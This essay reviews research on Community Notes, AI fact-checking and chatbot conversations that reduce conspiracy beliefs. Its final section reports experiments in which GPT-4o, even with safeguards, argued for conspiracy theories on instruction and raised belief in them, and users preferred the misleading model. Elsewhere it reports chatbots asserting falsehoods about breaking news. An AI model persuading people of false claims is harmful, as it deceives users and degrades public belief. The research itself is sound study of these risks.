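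Hoes and colleagues found that general messages about misinformation made people doubt true claims more, while Pennycook and colleagues found that warning labels on some headlines made unlabelled true ones more credible. The results probably differ because a label on one headline suggests that unlabelled headlines are true, whereas a general message doesn't tell readers which claims to doubt. Community Notes are more like the labels.

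### When an AI does the confirming

AI fact-checks once failed mainly because they didn't identify true claims as true. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, human-written fact-checks improved discernment mostly by raising belief in true headlines by 15.6 percentage points and willingness to share them by 9.6 points. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 of the true ones false and gave no clear verdict on the other 13, often because it had no information on the event.

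Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when the AI labelled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it gave an uncertain verdict. When it correctly labelled a headline true, people were 11.1 points more willing to share that headline.

Newer models with web search confirm far more true claims. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed political headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1. Each chatbot drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, plus fact-checking sites where possible. Depending on the version, the chatbots identified 80 to 91 percent of true headlines as true and 85 to 91 percent of false ones as false. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation.

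| Change in trust | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct confirmations changed trust slightly more than correct debunkings did. They worked across party lines, although in the first experiment a chatbot that seemed politically distant was less effective at confirming headlines that favoured the other side. But a true headline lost about as much trust from a wrong verdict as it gained from a right one, so confirmation is only worthwhile if the checker is right much more often than it is wrong. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from participants guessing what the researchers expected.

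A short label may be enough to change beliefs. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), perceived accuracy changed with ChatGPT's labels, which ranged from "inaccurate" to "accurate". The size of the effect depended on participants' politics.

### How far could a visible confirmation carry a true claim?

In the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, a "TRUE" label raised willingness to share a true headline from 40.9 to 46.0 percent, an increase of about an eighth. In the cascade example from the beginning, where each share of a true claim leads to 0.8 others, the same proportional increase would raise 0.8 to 0.9 and double the average total from 5 shares to 10.

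The drop from 40.9 to 35.2 percent for unlabelled headlines would lower 0.8 to about 0.69 and the average total to 3.2 shares. If both effects also occurred on a platform, true claims as a whole would gain shares only if at least a quarter of them were confirmed. If readers on X don't infer anything from a missing label, even a few confirmations would help.

This calculation assumes that the confirmation appears as soon as the claim is posted. If it took as long as a Community Note, most of the sharing would already have happened. Bridging could also direct confirmations to the wrong posts, because a surprising fact about an animal would easily win approval from both sides, while a true claim about a disputed election might never win it.

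### Gaming and annoyance

A visible confirmation would be valuable to a post's author, especially since X pays some users for views. Supporters could organise to approve one, just as a Telegram channel organised its subscribers to vote down a correction. The bridging algorithm makes this harder, but raters who have learned to look like opponents could still get a poor note approved.

Authors could also seek confirmation for posts that are literally true but misleading. Wack and Warren had Claude classify the 171 visible notes on posts that Grok had judged true. Of these, 37.4 percent did not dispute the post's main claim but criticised its framing, a missing or outdated detail, or something similar. Labelling these posts "true" would have endorsed the false impression along with the fact. A confirmation would therefore have to specify what it confirms, for instance that a video is genuine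 and from the stated date.

Readers might also tire of notes that confirm what they already believe. Because every visible note now signals a problem, people who only glance at a confirmation could mistake it for a warning. X could show fewer confirmations by limiting them to posts that many users have questioned, and could give them a different colour or heading.

### No field test yet

No one appears to have measured how a visible confirmation affects sharing on a real platform. Wack and Warren note that research on confirming true claims consists largely of survey experiments, and that a major meta-analysis of fact-checking left out favourable verdicts because there were too few studies of them. Their own data don't show whether people believed Grok's answers.

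X hides "not misleading" notes whatever their score, so researchers also can't compare posts just above and below the display threshold, the way Renault and colleagues did for corrections. X would have to run an experiment itself. It could show confirmations that meet its usual standard to a random half of users and hide them from the rest, then compare how often each half reposts the confirmed posts, other true posts and false ones.

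## Would reliable checking make people post more accurate claims?

Corrections and confirmations apply to posts that already exist. Checking could achieve more if it also changed what people write, because they might then hold back false claims that no checker would have found.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the hopeful case. The argument goes roughly as follows:

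1. AI makes checking cheap. Forethought estimates that assessing a post and drafting a note costs between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.
2. Cheap checking catches more falsehoods, and catches them sooner.
3. People lose reputation when others catch them posting falsehoods.
4. Honesty then pays better than lying, so people post more accurate claims.

Forethought proposes five tools. One would extend Community Notes to the whole internet, with AI writing the notes and predicting which ones readers would find helpful, so that a note could appear before many people had rated it. The other four would highlight misleading rhetoric, track how reliable public figures have been, test AI systems for bias and flattery, and trace claims back to their evidence. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from discouraging people from lying.

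### How often would a note have to appear?

Suppose someone can write a false post that earns 100, in views, money or satisfaction, or a true one that earns 60. A note halves what the false post earns and costs its author another 20 in reputation. If p is the chance of getting a note, the false post earns on average

100 − p × (50 + 20) = 100 − 70p.

This falls below 60 only when p exceeds 40/70, or about 57 percent. In general, honesty pays when

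p > (false post's gain − true post's gain) / (gain lost to the note + reputation cost).

All these numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| | Gain lost to the note | Reputation cost | True post earns | Honesty pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 20 | 60 | 57% |
| No reputation cost | 50 | 0 | 60 | 80% |
| High reputation cost | 50 | 100 | 60 | 27% |
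| Late note | 15 | 20 | 60 | never |
| Late note, and truth pays almost as well | 15 | 20 | 90 | 29% |

The late note is the realistic case, since Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut a post's total reposts by only 14.9 percent on average. In that case, with a reputation penalty of 20, lying would still benefit the poster even if every false post got a note. Even in the baseline, AI writers could double coverage from 15 to 30 percent of false posts without giving this poster a reason to change, because the false post's earnings would fall only from 89.5 to 79.

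Mistaken notes weaken the incentive further. If one in ten true posts also got a note and the same penalties, a true post would earn 55 on average and the baseline threshold would rise to 64 percent.

Forethought adds that the damage to a liar's reputation depends on how honest everyone else is. Where lying is common, another lie shocks nobody, whereas people in an honest community investigate suspicious claims and punish liars. Suppose the damage is 5 in a dishonest community and 100 in an honest one. Honesty is then the better choice when the chance of being caught is above 73 percent in the dishonest community, but above only 27 percent in the honest one. If notes reach half of all false posts, liars keep lying in the dishonest community and honest people stay honest in the other. A large but temporary improvement in checking could therefore have a lasting effect, while a small permanent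 one might have none.

### Do authors lose anything when they get a note?

People don't seem to lose followers when a community note appears on one of their posts. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts from 2024. They compared accounts whose posts displayed a note with accounts whose notes had not appeared yet or never did, and found no meaningful decline in followers in the two weeks after a post. The sample excludes small accounts and those with more than ten notes. Followers may also stay but trust the account less, which follower counts don't measure.

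Evidence on how notes affect engagement is mixed. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Approach Tackling Misinformation Affect Audience Engagement?*, found that notes can increase engagement with an author in the short term but decrease it in the long term. A newer study of corrected authors found fewer reposts and replies per post in the first week after a note, though its researchers call this analysis exploratory. If a note brings an author more attention at first, the reputation penalty in the model could briefly be negative.

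### What authors post after a note

That newer study is also the most direct test of whether posters adapt. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X around 57,935 events between October 2022 and June 2024. About half of the events were posts with a visible note, and the rest were similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. If a note appeared ten hours after a post, the researchers gave the matched post an imaginary correction time of ten hours too. They then compared how much the accounts in each group posted in the four weeks before and after the correction time.

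After a first note, authors posted 0.1 percent less than the comparison group would suggest, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to +2.6 percent. A large fall in posting is therefore unlikely. To see whether the posts became more accurate, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini rate how misleading posts from the four days before and after the note were. The number of misleading posts rose by 3.8 percent, which could be due to chance, and their share of all posts hardly changed.

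The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand reacted differently, posting 10.2 percent more after their first note. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3 percent, but this increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The misleading share of their posts stayed about the same, so these accounts seem to have posted more of everything.

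They may have been defying the correction or responding to attention. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) reports that members of online communities posted more often after negative feedback, while those who got no feedback posted less.

The matching does not make the two groups identical. Notes that win approval from both sides may be on clearer falsehoods, and people who post clear falsehoods may behave differently afterwards for reasons other than the note. This is less of a worry because the two groups' posting followed similar trends before the notes. The data also exclude accounts that had been suspended, deleted or made private by the time of collection.

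A bigger limitation for Forethought's argument is that the study measures only how people react to notes on their own posts. If the existence of Community Notes makes everyone on X more careful, both groups change equally and the comparison cannot detect the effect.

### Deleting a post is easier than changing habits

Notes lead some authors to delete their posts. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), an earlier version of the repost study, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that authors had deleted 17.3 percent of posts with a visible note and 9.8 percent of posts with only hidden notes. In the final version, Chuai and colleagues estimate that a visible note raises the odds of deletion by 94.3 percent.

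*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* found a smaller effect by comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below the display threshold. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, which describes the study, people were 32 percent more likely to delete a post if its note was public. Verified users were particularly quick to do so. Huaxia Rui, one of the researchers, attributes this to people's fear for their online reputation.

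If Rui is right, many authors care how a note makes them look. But they lose little by deleting a post, because it has usually had most of its reposts by the time the note appears. Deletion also doesn't seem to signal a change of habits. In the study of corrected authors, Chuai and colleagues found no significant difference in later posting between authors who deleted the noted post and those who kept it.

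An older experiment found that corrections can make some later sharing worse. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* reports that Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. Automated accounts that looked human replied politely that the story might not be true and linked to a fact-check. Over the next 24 hours, the quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1 percent, and the language in their retweets became about 3 percent more toxic. Tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse.

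Mosleh's co-author David Rand suggests that a public correction makes people think about embarrassment instead of accuracy, which would matter most for quick decisions such as retweets. Notes may not have this effect, because a note approved by people on both sides is different from a stranger's reply. But the newer study counted only original posts, so it would have missed any effect on retweets.

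### Politicians respond to scrutiny

Fact-checking has worked better on people who have a public career to lose. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) ran an experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine American states before the 2012 election. They sent some of them three letters warning that a bad fact-check could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The accuracy of 1.3 percent of these legislators was later questioned in fact-checks or news articles, compared with 2.8 percent of the others.

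Those percentages represent only 5 and 22 people, and the result was significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The researchers also counted public criticism, not false statements. They found no sign that the legislators spoke less, but the letters may have led the legislators to make fewer specific claims.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) examined the statements themselves in *Fact-Checking Politicians*. Over ten weeks in 2021, the Italian fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica published one check a week on a false statement by a randomly selected member of parliament, and tagged the politician on Twitter. For up to eight weeks afterwards, the 10 politicians it checked made fewer false statements than the 45 it did not check. But they did not make more correct statements than before. Instead, they said less or made claims that nobody could verify.

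The incentive model can produce the same result if the poster has a third option. Suppose a claim too vague to get a note earns 80. Once p exceeds 29 percent, the poster switches from the false claim to the vague one. The true claim earns only 60, so no amount of checking makes it the best choice. People would believe fewer outright falsehoods, but accurate claims would not become more common.

### Are notes too rare, or do posters not care?

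Notes are rare. In the study of corrected authors, 64.1 percent of the accounts had only one noted post, so many authors could dismiss a note as bad luck. If rarity were the whole explanation, authors should become more careful as notes accumulate. Chuai and colleagues found no significant change in how much authors posted after the second to fifth notes, or after the sixth and later ones. This is only partial evidence, because this test did not measure accuracy, and even these authors may receive no note on most of their misleading posts.

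The Italian experiment is further evidence that how rarely claims are checked matters less than how much people lose when they are caught. Pagella Politica checked only one statement a week from the whole group, yet the politicians it checked became more careful. In the model, a reputation loss of 500 would make honesty the better choice at a p of just 7 percent. X users who keep their followers after a note have much less to lose.

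But some people who post false claims care about the truth and believe what they post, so the threat of a note gives them no reason to hold back. Forethought suggests a tool that could help them by warning writers about misleading or badly supported claims before they publish.

Others may care about accuracy only when they need readers to believe them. In Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's experiments (*Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, 2025), most participants who had to persuade someone told the truth even when they had an incentive to lie, while most of those who did not have to persuade anyone lied. An account that X pays for views is more like the participants who did not have to persuade anyone, since X still counts views from people who doubt the post.

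### Weak checking could even increase lying

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, argue that someone who doesn't mind getting caught may respond to better checking by lying more. In their example, politicians always want a war, and voters support one only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Suppose war would be good in 25 of 100 cases. Without fact-checkers, politicians can call for war in those 25 cases and in another 25 where it would be bad. Half of their claims that war would be good are then true, which is just enough for voters to support it.

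If fact-checkers expose half of all lies, voters have more reason to trust the claims that nobody has exposed. Politicians can then lie in 50 cases instead of 25. Fact-checkers expose 25 of these lies and the other 25 succeed, as many as before. Fewer lies succeed only when checkers expose more than two thirds of them, because politicians then run out of bad wars to promote. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which better detection increases lying when detection is weak and reduces it when detection is strong.

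People may not be this calculating. Samad, an economist at Utah State University, tested the prediction in a laboratory and found that participants did not lie more when a fact-check might expose them. Samad attributes this to a dislike of lying. The theory also depends on readers trusting unflagged claims more, but so few posts on X carry notes that a missing note means little. That could change if AI made checking much more common but still far from complete.

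### Could reliability scores raise the cost?

Forethought's proposal for tracking reliability most directly addresses the lack of reputational harm from posting inaccurate claims. An AI system would collect a public figure's past statements, check factual claims against primary sources and predictions against what happened, and show readers the resulting score. Unlike a note on a single post, the score would apply across an author's posts. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, but many readers could use the same assessment.

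Authors could improve their scores by deleting old mistakes, as many already do when a note appears, or by saying only safe and boring things. Forethought suggests recording who deletes posts and measuring how interesting people's claims are. For vague claims, it suggests averaging the score over plausible interpretations, which might discourage the evasion seen in Italy.

Getting people to use the scores could be harder. Forethought expects that most people won't seek out such tools, so platforms or browsers would have to build them in, and unreliable sources would have a reason to attack the ratings. Followers who stay with an author after one of the author's posts gets a note may also ignore a low score.

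## Can a conversation with a chatbot correct false beliefs?

People who post false claims because they believe them might stop posting them if someone changed their minds. Debunking means presenting facts and arguments against a false claim to someone who believes it or is unsure. Debunking has usually had little effect on people who believe conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two people may believe the same theory for quite different reasons. A large language model can respond to whatever reasons a person gives.

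Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, and most later experiments follow their design.

1. A participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing and the evidence that persuaded them.
2. A model condenses this into one sentence, and the participant rates it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis leaves out people who give a rating below 50.
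3. The researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group discusses the theory with a model that knows their reasons and has instructions to talk them out of it. The control group discusses something unrelated with the model, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.
4. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average, everyone rates the same sentence again.
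5. The researchers repeat the question later, in this case after ten days and after two months.

The control group is necessary because people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them.

In two experiments with 2,190 participants, discussing a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in it by about 20 percent. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4 percent of those who discussed their theory rated their belief below 50 out of 100 afterward, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. Two months later, belief in the discussed theories had not risen significantly. The effect was only about 6 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

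A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a selection of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. Accuracy matters here because models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

### Facts do most of the work

The first study could not show why the conversations worked. Participants might have responded to the evidence, to the model's politeness, or to the idea that a machine has no political side. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Its first experiment randomly assigned 1,290 conspiracy believers to one of eight versions of the conversation.

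| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
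| Model persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. In that version, the model still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate role for the other features. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. The version without facts removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

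### Does it have to be a conversation?

In a second experiment with 903 people, Costello and colleagues compared a full conversation with a single message from GPT-5.2 that addressed the participant's own reasons for their belief. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 points after the conversation and 1.4 points in the control group. They estimate that the message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent.

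A general list of facts reduced belief much less than a conversation about the participant's theory did. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a fact sheet with 15 sourced points about a recent event. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fact sheet reduced belief by about 1 more point and the conversation by about 7 more.

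The likely reason is that a general list misses most people's arguments. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues sorted the claims that participants made to support their beliefs. Sixty percent of the claims about the "Great Replacement", a theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, each came from only one participant.

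Written text can still work if it addresses a specific claim. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested AI-written warnings on 5,432 American voters just before the 2024 election. Participants learned why certain rumours about voter fraud were false and then read articles that promoted those rumours. A warning written as a static article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as a chatbot that gave the same information. However, only a tenth of participants got the static version, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) also found that giving people many accurate facts had a lasting effect.

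This is encouraging for Community Notes, since a note also presents evidence about one specific claim. But a note cannot address each reader's reasons for believing the claim.

### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, though GPT-4o wrote all the replies. The label made no significant difference among the 955 participants. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5.

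In their comments afterwards, 45 percent of the people in that group clearly referred to the expert as a person, and 21 percent suspected the expert was an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that labelling the chatbot as an AI did matter. People with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4. Their belief fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 points when they thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

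The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left a more trusting group. Even if none of those 87 had changed their minds, the average fall in the "human" group would still have been about 9 points. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the source when the subject is their own health, and that they may have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment.

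Both studies suggest that the effect doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine. The effect is a little larger among people who trust AI more, but *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and estimated an effect of 10.7 points even among people with fairly low trust. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who saw a model as politically biased were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

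### When little is known yet

Most of these experiments concern old theories on which there is plenty of evidence, such as those about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether a model could also help in the first days after an event. They studied the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 conspiracy believers, and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. The conversations used two versions of Google's Gemini.

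The effects of about 7 points were smaller than in most experiments on older theories, but still surprisingly large. Investigators had published almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the model used fewer facts than in conversations about older theories and more often argued that missing information is not evidence of a plot. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model relied on those facts. A new theory may also be easier to weaken because its supporters have not had time to collect evidence for it.

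In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model generated the false claim that he had not been murdered. Grok made similar mistakes about breaking news on X.

The experiments also started too late to show what a chatbot could do about the first wave of sharing. The experiment on the Trump shooting began three days after it, and the one on the Kirk shooting began six days after.

The researchers used follow-up surveys to test whether the conversations had made people less suspicious of later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan. A month later, the Kirk conversations had reduced belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but the reduction was no longer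 statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

### Beliefs tied to politics and prejudice

Antisemitic conspiracy theories seem especially hard to correct because they are centuries old and often go with dislike of Jews. Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of them. Talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did, about as much as in the original study.

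On average, participants did not come to see Jews more favourably. But among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. The conversations changed beliefs less among the most antisemitic participants.

Belief that fraud decided the 2020 American election was harder to reduce. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues ran two experiments with about 1,800 Republicans who believed this. Conversations that addressed their specific evidence reduced belief by only 2 to 4 points, depending on the question and on which participants the analysis included. The conversations did not significantly increase confidence that officials would count votes fairly in 2024.

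In the original study, belief in theories about 2020 election fraud fell by 10.6 points. Inattentive participants are probably not the main reason for the difference, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found an 11-point effect on other theories among participants recruited by the same company. People may have been less willing to concede anything because another election with Trump on the ballot was approaching.

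According to the abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy*, the strongest deniers changed their minds the most. In the first experiment, die-hard believers did lose more confidence in their own claim than other participants (6.2 points versus 2.8), but in the second they lost less (2.9 versus 5.2).

### Lasting beliefs, but no lasting skill

The original study found practically no decline in the effect over two months, even when the researchers assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old belief. The antisemitism study provides weaker evidence that the effect lasts. Average belief among people who had talked to the chatbot was 82 before the conversation, 67 immediately afterwards and 70 about five weeks later. Because belief in the control group had fallen in the meantime, Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the initial effect remained.

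A lasting change of mind about one theory would be more useful if it also made people better at judging new claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied 67 people for a month. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

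With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more of the fake ones.

This doesn't prove that the chatbot made people worse at spotting fake news. The study had no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI, so participants may have done worse because they were tired or bored. Their scores at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, are a better test of lasting skill. By week 4 these scores had fallen by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Plausible values range from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so a substantial improvement is unlikely.

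The chatbot's help may also be less reliable in practice than in the study, because Rani and colleagues had removed in advance the six items that it got wrong. Participants usually accepted its verdict, switching their answer in 81 percent of the conversations in which they had started out wrong.

The original study did find some carry-over. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by 3 points on average and was still 2.5 points lower after two months. This is compatible with people gaining no lasting skill, since someone can become more doubtful about secret plots without learning to recognise a fake photo.

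However, a more suspicious person may also reject true claims. Most of these experiments mainly measure belief in a false claim, so they cannot show whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones. In the original study, about 1 percent of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of experiments on people. The model did not reduce their belief, but they were too few to support a firm conclusion.

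### Are participants just being polite?

Participants might lower their rating of a belief to please the researchers while privately believing it as much as before, since eight minutes of argument against it make the desired answer obvious.

If people reported less belief mainly to please the chatbot, one that disagreed without giving facts should have worked nearly as well, because its disagreement was just as clear. In *Just the Facts*, such a chatbot achieved about a third of the usual reduction. In a similar check by Rabb and colleagues, the full conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than only reading that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not increase the effect either, and few people would still be trying to please a chatbot two months later.

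These checks make it unlikely that politeness explains most of the effect. They don't rule it out completely, because sticking to a belief may be more embarrassing after hearing a dozen facts against it than after simply being told it is wrong.

### Most participants still believe

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, a full conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9, still on the "true" side of the scale. Of the participants who began above 50, 23 percent ended below it. The other 77 percent ended undecided or still inclined to believe the theory.

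The researchers reply that earlier attempts at debunking had achieved much less with people who already believed a theory, and that even a partial change contradicts the view that believers ignore evidence. That is a fair answer to the psychological question, but for a platform that wants fewer people to promote a theory, the number of believers who give it up matters more.

### Who would start the conversation?

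Participants in these experiments were mostly Americans who took surveys for money. Costello and colleagues point out that participants signed up without knowing the subject would be conspiracy theories, and that relatively few left once they found out. In the Trump experiment, however, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with 3 from the unrelated chat and none from the fact sheet. The researchers counted people who quit as unchanged, so the dropouts do not inflate the results.

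Staying in a paid survey is very different from choosing to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with you. If 2 percent of believers talked to one and their belief fell by 15 points, average belief among all believers would fall by 0.3 points. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that many entrenched believers would probably not take part, and Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge.

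Anyone can try the chatbot on the researchers' website, DebunkBot.com. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Bittel reports that teachers have used it in lessons on critical thinking, but gives no figures for how many people use it or how many of them believe a conspiracy theory when they arrive. Classroom use is also weak evidence of what believers would do on their own, because the students are required to use it.

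Costello and colleagues suggest that search engines could answer searches about conspiracy theories with tailored summaries, or that AI accounts could reply to people who post them. The result for single messages makes this more promising, because a believer would only have to read one reply. On X, though, the replies would have to be much easier to see than Grok's usually are.

### Private beliefs

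These experiments measure the beliefs people report in surveys. In the original study, people who had discussed their theory with the model also said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with its supporters. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it. The researchers did not check whether anyone actually unfollowed an account or posted differently.

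Someone whose belief falls from 80 to 66 might stop sharing the theory out of doubt, or might keep sharing it because friends enjoy it. The samples may also include few heavy sharers. To find out whether debunking reduces the theory's spread, researchers would have to include heavy sharers and follow their accounts for some weeks after the conversation.

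## Does AI persuasion favour true claims, and does it change what people share?

In the debunking experiments, researchers told the model to argue against false beliefs, but anyone else could tell it to argue for them. If a model argues equally well for either side, making arguments easier to produce gives true claims no advantage, and the side that reaches more people persuades more people.

True claims might still have an advantage, because there is usually more evidence for them and people often recognise a weak argument. But a model that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and hardly anyone checks facts during a conversation.

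*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, on whether AI persuasion favours true claims. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Because participants were undecided, they had similar room to move in either direction, which made the comparison fair. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and only 2 percent true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

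In the first experiment, participants talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o and had similar results, with belief rising by 11.9 points or falling by 12.9. The safeguards made little difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to.

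Participants also preferred the model that misled them. In both experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. This may be because a secret plot is more surprising than its refutation, and a model that promotes a theory someone half believes is partly agreeing with them.

Two results were more favourable to true claims. In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. And when a second chatbot rebutted the false claims the model had made in promoting a theory, belief fell to 5.8 points below its original level. One participant's belief in the second experiment that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

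But this correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had read the whole earlier conversation. Few people misled by a chatbot in daily life would get a correction like this. Because the researchers corrected everyone straight away, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### Can listeners tell when a chatbot is wrong?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses. It was also more persuasive than professional canvassers, by 5.9 points. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the next five to ten months, but by then the human persuaders' effect was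 no longer detectable.

AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had been coached by then. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. How strongly participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

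People do better when they already know something about the subject. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants earned money for correct answers on a two-option quiz. Those working alone got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

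Honest arguments removed about 41 percent of the errors people made when working alone (12.2 of 29.8 points), while deceptive ones turned about 22 percent of their correct answers wrong (15.1 of 70.2). The loss was larger in points because people started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Proportionally, honest arguments had the advantage, probably because many participants already knew the answer. They would have less knowledge to rely on when judging a rumour about something that happened an hour ago.

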